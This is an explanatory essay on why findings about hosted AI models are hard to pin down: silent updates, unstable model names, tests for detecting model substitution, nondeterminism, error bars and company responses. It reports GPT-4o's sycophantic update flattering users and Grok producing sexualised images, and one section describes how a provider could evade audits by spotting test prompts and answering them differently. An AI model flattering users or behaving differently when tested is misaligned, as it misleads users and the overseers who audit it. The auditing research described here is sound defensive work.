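xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in July 2025, but the chatbot kept its name. Reviewers who tested "Grok" on 5 July and on 8 July may therefore have examined different systems without knowing it.

### Names and hashes

Software engineers use a hash to deal with this problem. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. After the xz Utils backdoor was discovered, administrators could check which version they had installed.

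Other labels identify a version less reliably. Git, the program most developers use to track their code, gives every saved version its own hash. Developers can also add a tag, such as a release number, which normally stays with one version, although someone can move it. A branch name always refers to the latest version on that branch. The name of a hosted model works much like a branch name, but reviewers often cite it as if it identified one fixed version.

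*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a model's name directs a request to a service, which puts together a configuration when the request arrives. The provider can update the weights, prompts, filters, settings and hardware at different times without changing the name.

### How a claim loses its object

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. Let *i* be the name, *r* the mechanism that leads from the name to a working system, and *C* the context in which people want to rely on a finding, such as a period of time or a group of countries. Then r(i; c) is the configuration that someone reaches on a particular occasion *c*. The name is stable if everyone in that context reaches the same configuration *s*:

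stable(r, i, C) holds when r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A claim about the system is "bound" if the system's name is stable in this sense and still leads to a system, and "unbound" otherwise. A name can be stable for an afternoon but not for a year, or within one country but not across two.

Suppose that Tarn, the invented company, offers its tenants' chatbot only as a hosted service called Tarn 2. In March the housing lawyer asks 200 questions and finds the legal deadline missing from 60 answers. In April Tarn rewrites the system prompt without announcing it. In May the university group asks the same questions and finds the deadline missing from 9 answers. The name *i* is "Tarn 2" and the context *C* runs from March to May, but r(i; March) and r(i; May) are different configurations, so the lawyer's claim is unbound.

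Her claim is still true of the March system, but nobody outside Tarn can access that system to check. The university group cannot tell whether she made a mistake, the group marked the answers differently, or Tarn changed the chatbot, so Tarn can dismiss her finding as careless work. It would be just as bad if she had found no fault in March and Tarn had introduced one in April, because the company could have kept quoting her.

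### GPT-4o in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

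ChatGPT users saw the name GPT-4o throughout. Someone who tested the model on the Saturday and published on the Wednesday would have described a version that was no longer available. Users could also get different versions on the same day, because OpenAI switched versions gradually and had first tested the update on a small number of people. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

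OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Its own tests had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. An announcement would have given outsiders a reason to look for what those tests had missed. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning. If OpenAI restored the old version exactly, those evaluations became valid again within a week, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had done so.

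### Grok and the image scandal

In late December 2025, reports emerged that people on X were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Over the next few weeks, whether Grok would do this came to depend on who was asking, where they were and which product they used.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered it free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would also block users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". According to Matthews (2026), a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics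 found that Grok's website still produced nudity that Grok on X would not. Two testers could therefore have correctly reported opposite results for "Grok" on the same day if one used it on X and the other used the website.

A company may also leave a product out of a review by not counting it as part of the system. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She found that Grok comes in three variants, and argues that it belongs in the reports either as part of X or as a related system. The European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed these risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not reached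 a decision when Vergnolle wrote in early December 2026.

Ristea and Mavroudis say that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem, and that this effectively broke the audit trail. Outsiders can't tell which version ran when, but European Commission investigators may be able to reconstruct this from X's internal records. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* reports that X had to keep its records on the chatbot until the end of 2026.

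### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Programmers who use OpenAI's models through its developer service have had one clue about changes, a "system fingerprint" included in many replies. OpenAI describes this code as identifying the configuration behind the reply and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that something has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt under six model names, from one account with the same settings. They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name. Four of the names include a date and are supposed to refer to a fixed version.

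| Model name | Share of replies with the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, undated | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable of the six names returned 37 different fingerprints in two months. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of them is stable enough to support a claim.

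But a changed fingerprint need not mean changed behaviour. OpenAI does not say exactly what goes into the fingerprint. It might change because a request went to a different group of servers, or after a routine software update that left the weights alone. Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the answers, so their data cannot show whether the models behaved differently. They count a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a new fingerprint alone does not establish that.

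Some of the study's results suggest that fingerprints may vary a lot within a version without the versions being mixed up. The undated name GPT-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the May or November versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says that the undated name pointed to the August version at the time. The study shows that the fingerprint cannot serve as a hash, but not that OpenAI altered its dated models. OpenAI is phasing out the fingerprint field and has left it out of its newer developer interface, so researchers may soon lose even this clue.

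### Testing whether two services run the same model

To find out whether behaviour has changed, an outsider has to compare many answers from each service with a statistical test. One answer from each is not enough, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and small numerical differences between machines can alter the output even at temperature zero.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for companies that host open-weight models. It works as follows.

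1. The tester runs the published weights on her own computers to get reference answers.
2. She chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. She has both her own copy and the hosted service continue each passage ten times.
3. She compares answers to the same prompt character by character. This gives her the average similarity within the reference answers, within the service's answers, and between the two sets.
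4. She adds the two "within" figures and subtracts twice the "between" figure to get a distance.
5. She shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the distance, many times over. If the real distance is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the service is probably not running the reference model as published.

For example, if answers match at 40 per cent of positions both within each set and between the sets, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If answers match at only 30 per cent of positions between the sets, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2.

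In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some of the differences were larger than those between two different models. Each test cost less than a dollar in fees.

Failing the test does not prove that a company cheated. Many hosts save money by quantising a model, or storing its weights with less precision, and others may add a hidden watermark or get a setting wrong. A different model is also not always worse. On programming tasks, the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. Still, users expected the model they had chosen, and only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect its answers. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together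 AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

A provider can easily notice this test, because the tester sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with her own copy of the reference model, then ranks them together with the service's answer by how predictable their wording is to that model. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 prompts its ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch up, the service is running something different from the reference model.

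This test reliably detected hidden prompts meant to switch off a model's safeguards. It was much weaker at detecting mild quantisation, and almost never detected the 8-bit versions of two of the three models, which keep more precision than 4-bit versions. It was less sensitive to formatting than the 2024 test, which reported a difference every time for one host because that host left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the 2024 test rarely reported a difference.

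Honest hosts also choose different temperatures, add default prompts or discourage repetition, often without saying so. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate these choices from the secret use of a cheaper model for some requests. They give each answer a score based on how surprising it is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>)

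Here s<sub>t</sub> is how surprising the word at position *t* is, H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise under the model at that point, and σ<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of that surprise. A typical answer scores near zero. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that brings them closest to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set-up, more than 7 such answers out of 200 raised an alarm. If a provider secretly used another model for a tenth of its answers, about 20 of the 200 would come from that model.

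The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 services that appeared to be honest. With 200 requests, it detected a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Mei and colleagues also adjusted the two earlier tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, and neither detected any of the 10 per cent substitutions in the main comparison. Their company, TokenRhythm Technologies, made those adjustments, so an independent comparison would be useful.

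The test mostly missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model. When the older version came from its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap for open evaluation because a silent update often replaces one version of a model with a closely related one.

An outsider has no weights to use as a reference for a closed model, but can adapt the 2024 method by saving a service's answers and comparing them with later ones. Someone who had done this with GPT-4o before 24 April 2025 could probably have detected the update soon after it arrived. The comparison would not have shown which part of the system had changed, or whether the change was for the worse.

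### What a provider could do to evade the tests

Most silent changes are routine maintenance, not attempts to deceive. But a provider that wanted to hide a cheaper model could use it for only a small share of requests. It could also try to recognise tests and answer them with the advertised model, or adjust the replacement to imitate the original on the prompts that testers normally use. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

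Testers can make their requests look like ordinary traffic and send them from different accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest publishing some of the prompts, keeping others secret, and regularly changing the secret ones. A provider that had prepared for the public prompts would pass on those and fail on the rest. However, the public would have to take the secret part of the test on trust, as it does CAISI's unpublished benchmark. If a provider learns the prompts, no test of this kind can prove which system it is running.

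### Remedies that need the provider's help

A provider could publish a hash of its weights, prompts and settings each time it updates a model. This takes little effort and does not reveal the weights. But outsiders who don't have the files cannot recalculate the hash, and the provider could publish one while running something else. The hash is still useful as a commitment, because if the files come out later, through a release or a lawsuit, anyone can check whether they match it. The provider also has to decide what to include, because a system prompt that contains the current date would change the hash every day.

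Attested hardware can show that a particular configuration produced a particular answer. The provider runs the model in a sealed part of a processor, which records the software and weights it has loaded and signs each answer with a key tied to that record. If Tarn had used this system, the lawyer's transcripts from March and the university group's from May would have carried different signed records. Anyone comparing them would have known that Tarn had changed its chatbot, although the group still could not have tested the March version.

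Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation the strongest available remedy, but an expensive one. It needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a system for managing keys, and they say AI services do not yet have such a system. The public would have to trust the chip's maker, and a provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. The record would also omit any filter or prompt that the provider added outside the sealed area.

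A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider could prove that the model with a given hash produced a given answer while keeping the weights secret. Users could check the proof mathematically without trusting the provider's hardware. The obstacle is the computing required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. Researchers have since developed methods for language models, but in May 2026 Ristea and Mavroudis still described the field as active research.

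None of these measures lets a reviewer run an old model again. To allow that, the provider could place a copy in escrow with an independent body, which would release it on agreed terms. The release might come on a fixed date, or once public models are at least as capable in every area where the old one was considered dangerous. Reviewers could then check the copy against the published hash and repeat the original tests. The delay is a drawback, because by the time reviewers find a fault, the provider may have retired the model and the harm may be years old. Escrow also creates another copy of valuable weights to protect from theft.

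When releasing a model, a developer could combine these remedies by publishing a hash of the deployed version, running its safety tests on attested hardware that records every prompt and answer, and placing the same version in escrow. Zero-knowledge proofs could cover selected answers until the release date. Reviewers could eventually confirm that the developer had tested the model it deployed and had not edited the transcripts. But the developer could still rehearse the tests in private and record only a favourable run, so it would also have to commit in advance to which tests to run and how many times.

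## Repeating a result when outputs vary

Even when a reviewer knows exactly which system she tested, she or anyone else may get a different result on repeating the test. Published research on language models has a poor record of reproducibility. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers that used language models, from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that looked complete enough to run again, but only five proved usable. The team repeated the experiments from those five up to 30 times each and could not fully reproduce the results of any, though it partly reproduced those of two.

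Angermeir and colleagues tested reproducibility, meaning that another team gets the same result, within a stated precision, using the original materials. Replicability means that a team gets the same result with materials it has developed itself. A result can be replicable without being reproducible, since a paper with broken code may still describe its method well enough for another team to write its own.

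Most of the failures had little to do with AI. Thirty-five of the 85 papers supplied no code or data, and another 15 supplied files too incomplete to use. Even among the 18 promising papers, six had missing files and six had problems with the versions of other software they relied on. Half of the papers with a badge certifying that their files were reusable did not meet the badge's requirements a year later. Angermeir and colleagues did not ask the original researchers for help, which might have allowed them to reproduce a few more results.

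Changed models caused a different kind of failure. Five of the 18 papers relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn, and nobody outside the company can repair that. Other papers named a model without its exact version, so the team had to guess. Random variation in the models' answers came on top of this. The repeated runs help to tell the two apart:

| Experiment | Original result | Middle 95% of repeated runs |
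|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% |
| Translating programs from Go, success rate | 85.5% | 50.1–54.5% |
| Detecting security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% |
| Detecting security flaws, accuracy | 51.8% | 50.3–53.8% |

Chance cannot explain the translation results, because the best of 15 repeats from Python reached only 56 per cent. The most likely causes are a different version of GPT-4 or some difference in the set-up that the team had to rebuild, but the paper did not record enough detail to show which. The original figure for the precision of flaw detection was technically reproduced, since it falls within the range of the repeats, but this is not very informative because the range is so wide that almost any figure would fall within it.

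The repeats also contradicted part of one paper's conclusion. The paper had reported that adding certain information to the prompt helped a model to summarise code in Java, Python and PHP. With a newer version of the model, the method still helped slightly with Java but did worse than the simpler baseline with the other two languages.

### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Temperature is a setting for how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same question should get the same answer, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to rounding.

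Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up very long lists of numbers to produce each word, so the order of addition still affects the result.

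Even for the same question, the order in which the chip adds numbers depends on how busy the service is. To save time, a provider processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up a whole list of numbers by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a list between several cores and combine their subtotals.

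Thinking Machines Lab found that the calculations that produce a model's answers give exactly the same result every time if the batch is the same. This mostly rules out the explanation many engineers had given for varying outputs, that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

A tiny difference can change which word a model picks when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model on one set-up rated "know" at 49.75 per cent and "have" at 43.91 per cent. On another set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on the word it picked, so the two answers can become very different.

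Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference would not have mattered to a reviewer checking facts.

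The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This change made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model. In a separate speed test, a small model produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a version built into SGLang, a free program for running models. LMSYS recommended this version mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

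Even then, the answers may change on another type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that gives identical results on different chips by allowing only operations with rounding defined by a common standard. A reviewer can use tools like these on her own copy of an open-weight model but cannot install them on a hosted service. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues note in *GYROval* (2026) that hosted services currently do not guarantee identical answers.

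### How much the hardware can move a score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips at a time, and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, although the model and the questions stayed the same. Its best and worst scores must therefore have been at least 17 points apart, a difference of more than five problems.

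Much of this variation comes from the small number of problems, because each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points. The model also writes out long working, which leaves more places for two runs to diverge. Two models that answer more briefly varied by less than 2 points even on AIME.

Storing numbers in 32 bits instead of the usual 16 eliminated the variation on AIME but doubled the memory and time needed. Yuan and colleagues also developed a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, using about a third less memory than the full 32-bit version.

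Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that rounding also matters above temperature zero, where it noticeably shifts the probability of any word that is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. Averaging many runs largely cancels the effect, so a reviewer who can't control the hardware can still get a stable score. When Yuan and colleagues let the models choose words at random and averaged 64 runs on AIME, the standard deviation between set-ups fell below 0.9 points for all four models, even with ordinary 16-bit numbers.

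### Wording and test software

Rerunning the same question does not show how the model would answer if the reviewer had worded it differently. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite benchmark problems without changing the answers, with an average of about 20 versions of each. One problem asked for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, a small open-weight model, solved it in its original form and when the prompt addressed an artist arranging a shelf. When the prompt broke the problem into a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that it did not have enough information.

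Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent on the original wording of 500 school mathematics problems. It got only 38.2 per cent of the problems right in every wording, and 99.2 per cent right in at least one. A model that had a 95 per cent chance with each of 20 wordings, independently, would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36), so a user who rewords a question once should not expect Phi-4's accuracy to fall to 38 per cent. But its mistakes were spread over many more problems than the 6.6 per cent it got wrong in the original wording. Language models checked the rewritten problems and marked the answers, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare that marking with human judgement.

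*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in larger models. The researchers added typing errors, stray spaces and other harmless changes to standard benchmarks. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 per cent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that they ran each version only once, so some of these changes in ranking may be ordinary variation between runs.

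Irrelevant information can do more damage than typing errors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, took 60 graduate economics problems and added a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. Accuracy across 38 models fell by 12.3 points, and models that reason before answering were no better protected than the others. Real users often include irrelevant details, so a benchmark without such details may overstate how well a model will advise those users.

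The software around a model can make a bigger difference than any of this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models as coding agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They used two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its task and carry out the commands it writes. Devstral-2, an open-weight model, solved 63.5 per cent of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9 per cent with the other. Either figure therefore reflects the scaffold as much as the model.

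Many tests use a language model to grade the answers, which adds another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same grader marked four models' answers to factual questions under five wordings of its instructions. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to fourth. The wording seemed to have little effect on how well the grader agreed with people, so a reviewer could check a grader against human graders, find nothing wrong and still publish a ranking that another wording would overturn.

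### Identical answers or the same rate of faults

Two reviewers could agree about a model by getting identical answers, word for word, or by getting different answers that show the same pattern. In the second case, called agreement in distribution, both might find that a legal deadline is missing from about 30 per cent of the answers.

Repeating most findings about AI systems requires only agreement in distribution. In the invented example, thousands of users ask Tarn's chatbot similar questions and receive different answers. The housing lawyer's test estimated how often the advice is bad, which is what matters to these users. Another group that finds about the same rate has confirmed her finding, even if no two answers match.

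Identical output can even give a reviewer false confidence. If she gets the same answer 1,000 times from the deterministic software, she has learned no more about the model's range of behaviour than she would have from one answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has a good rule for ordinary tests, "One run is one draw", but repeated deterministic runs together count as only one draw.

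Identical output is sometimes worth the trouble. If Tarn accused the lawyer of inventing a transcript, she could settle the matter by regenerating it. An engineer tracing a fault needs to reproduce it. For these purposes, LMSYS's software accepts a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices even above temperature zero. A reviewer can run a model with 200 different seeds to learn how often it fails, and publish the seeds so that others can recreate each failure, provided they have the weights and a matching set-up.

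### How far apart two runs can be

To decide whether two results agree in distribution, a reviewer needs to know how much they would differ by chance. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each one correctly, every time it tries. The standard error, a measure of how far a single run's score typically strays from the true rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

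Both runs vary, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times that of a single run, or 4.0 points. In 95 per cent of cases the gap will be no more than 1.96 times that, about 7.8 points. One team could therefore score 76 per cent and another 83 without either having made a mistake.

Now suppose the model always gets the same 160 questions right and the other 40 wrong. It still scores 80 per cent, but now it does so every time. If a second team gets 79, something has changed in the model, the settings or the marking.

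Nobody can tell these two cases apart from one run, because both produce a single score of about 80 per cent. Most tests fall somewhere in between. If the model always answers 120 questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 80, the standard error is 2.2 points and two runs may differ by 6.2. In general, if p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of a right answer to question *i* and N is the number of questions, the variance between runs is

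Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>) / N<sup>2</sup>

The chance variation between two sets of answers is largest when every question is equally likely to produce a fault. Even then, with an average fault rate of 30 per cent, two sets of 200 answers from Tarn's chatbot should differ by no more than 18 faults in at least about 95 per cent of cases. The lawyer found 60 missing deadlines and the university group found 57, which is well within that limit. If the group had found only 9, chance could not have explained the difference.

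These figures concern the same 200 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between the variation from asking a model the same questions again and the variation from the choice of questions. Only the first affects the lawyer's claim about her own 200 questions. A claim about tenants' questions in general must allow for both, and repeating the test can't reduce the error from her choice of questions.

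A common mistake is to treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence. If the lawyer asks 200 questions ten times each, she has 2,000 answers, and the formula above would give a standard error of only 0.9 points for a score of 80 per cent. But if the model always answers each question the same way, she still knows only how it handles 200 questions, and the correct standard error for estimating its score on other questions is 2.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out much of the standard method for model tests. Didenko and colleagues quote his advice to average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from those averages.

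Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, a model answers 30 out of 30 questions correctly, and the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the model could never fail. But a model that failed about one question in ten would get a perfect score around 4 per cent of the time.

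A reviewer who wants to compare two models, or two versions of one model, should give both the same questions and compare the results question by question, so that a hard question counts against both. Wang gives the example of a model that scores about 50 per cent on a test of 164 programming problems. If the reviewer compares only the total scores, a second model has to score 11 points higher before the gap is statistically significant. If the reviewer compares the results question by question and averages many runs, a gap of 2 to 4 points is typically enough.

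Coding agents' scores vary enough between runs to affect published claims. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an announced improvement of 2 or 3 points based on single runs could easily be luck. They calculate that, with typical variation, reliably detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

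That much testing is expensive, and few volunteers could afford it for a large agent. Many faults can be confirmed with less. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a third of its answers, 50 answers will show the problem clearly enough.

### Rare faults

Suppose that once in every 1,000 answers, Tarn's chatbot tells a tenant to stop paying rent. The chance that a reviewer sees this at least once in *n* answers is

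1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

Suppose a chatbot gives a piece of bad advice in one of every 1,000 answers. A reviewer who collects 100 answers has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance, she needs about 2,995 answers. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, about 1,000 people will get the bad advice every day.

A rare fault is therefore easy to deny. If the lawyer finds it by luck and the university group then asks another 100 questions, the group has a 90.5 per cent chance of missing the fault. Tarn could then truthfully announce that independent researchers had failed to confirm the report, though this would hardly be evidence against it. To test the report fairly, the group would need either thousands of answers or the weights, seed and settings to recreate the original answer.

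The same arithmetic limits what a company can claim. If Tarn runs 2,995 tests and finds no faults, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million tests with no faults.

All of this assumes that the fault is equally likely every time, but one wording may trigger it often and others never. Three thousand repetitions of one question could miss a fault that a slightly different question would expose at once. So it is usually better to spread the runs over many wordings and topics than to repeat a few questions.

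### How temperature zero can mislead

Reviewers often set the temperature to zero to avoid this variation, but that doesn't fully work. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, scores varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the settings recommended by the models' developers. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same 93 tokens before continuing with "Let me search for" in one and "Let me check" in the other. Only one of the two runs fixed the bug.

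A bigger problem is that temperature zero can change the result. Suppose one word choice determines whether Tarn's chatbot mentions the deadline, and the chatbot omits the deadline 30 per cent of the time. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier option, so it mentions the deadline every time and the fault doesn't appear in the test. If it omitted the deadline 60 per cent of the time, it would omit it from every answer at temperature zero. In both cases the reviewer gets a consistent result that doesn't show how often users encounter the fault.

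The size of the effect varies among real models. DeepSWE-preview, another of the coding models, solved 31.4 per cent of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at zero. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. A reviewer can't know in advance how much temperature will affect the model she is testing.

A consistent answer can also be wrong. Akimitsu asked every question five times at temperature zero and got mostly stable answers. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied among several. A reviewer who trusted the most frequent answer would have confidently accepted wrong answers from the first group.

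*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic answers in general. In Didenko and colleagues' summary, it argues that testing one fixed answer understates what a model can do and hides its fragility and rare behaviours. This argument seems right for safety testing, which often aims to find rare behaviour. It is less persuasive for checking whether a model has changed, because a fixed answer makes even a small change visible. The sensible default is to test with the settings that users get, and to use temperature zero only when the product does or the question is about the software.

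### The minimum record

A finding that others can check needs a record of how the reviewer got it. At a minimum, she should publish:

1. The exact name and version of the model, the dates and times of the runs, and whether she used her own copy or a hosted service. For her own copy, a hash of the weights. For a hosted service, any version code that came with the answers.
2. Everything she sent, word for word, including the system prompt, any examples and the descriptions of any tools.
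3. The temperature and other settings, including the limit on length and any seeds. If she left a setting at its default, she should say so.
4. The scaffold and other software, with version numbers. If she ran the model herself, also the type and number of chips, the number format and the batch size.
5. How many times she asked each question, how she decided on that number, and any runs that crashed or that she left out.
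6. Every answer in full, including the ones without a fault.
7. The marking rules and who applied them. If a model did the marking, its version and instructions, and how often people agreed with it.
8. The result for each question, as well as the total and its margin of error.

Few researchers have published this much detail. Of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined, 50 reported their prompts, 29 gave the temperature and only 14 gave the other settings that control how a model picks words. Eight did not even name the model. Researchers can record most of these details by saving files as they work, but the details are much harder to reconstruct a year later, when the model may be gone.

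The full answers matter most, because other people can grade them again even if nobody can rerun the test. The questions are the only item a reviewer may have good reason to withhold, since a developer could train its next model on them. Akimitsu published his design, grading rules, code and results, but gives the 60 problems only to researchers who agree not to republish them or train on them. A reviewer who withholds the questions could at least publish a hash of them with the results.

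## Whether reported faults get fixed

Suppose the housing lawyer publishes a complete record of her test, and the university group confirms that Tarn's chatbot often leaves out the legal deadline. The last premise of the argument for open evaluation is that Tarn will then correct the fault or face a penalty. The best evidence on how AI companies respond to such findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues that Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026.

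### What companies did about 179 findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluations of leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classed 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risks.

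Using the companies' own standards makes the results harder for them to dismiss. But those standards mainly cover dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, so a chatbot's failure to mention a legal deadline would probably not have counted.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company to 154 of these 179 findings (86.0 per cent).

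The study counted a response only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Thanking the evaluators would not have counted, and neither would a fix that the company made without saying what prompted it. If Tarn read the lawyer's report and quietly added a line about the deadline to its prompt, tenants would get better advice, but a study like this one would record no response.

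The share of faults that companies left unfixed may therefore be lower than 86 per cent. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent. Companies may keep quiet because describing a safeguard could help attackers, because the fix may arrive as part of the next model, or because crediting an outsider could look like an admission of fault in a later lawsuit. Some findings were also only a few months old when the study came out.

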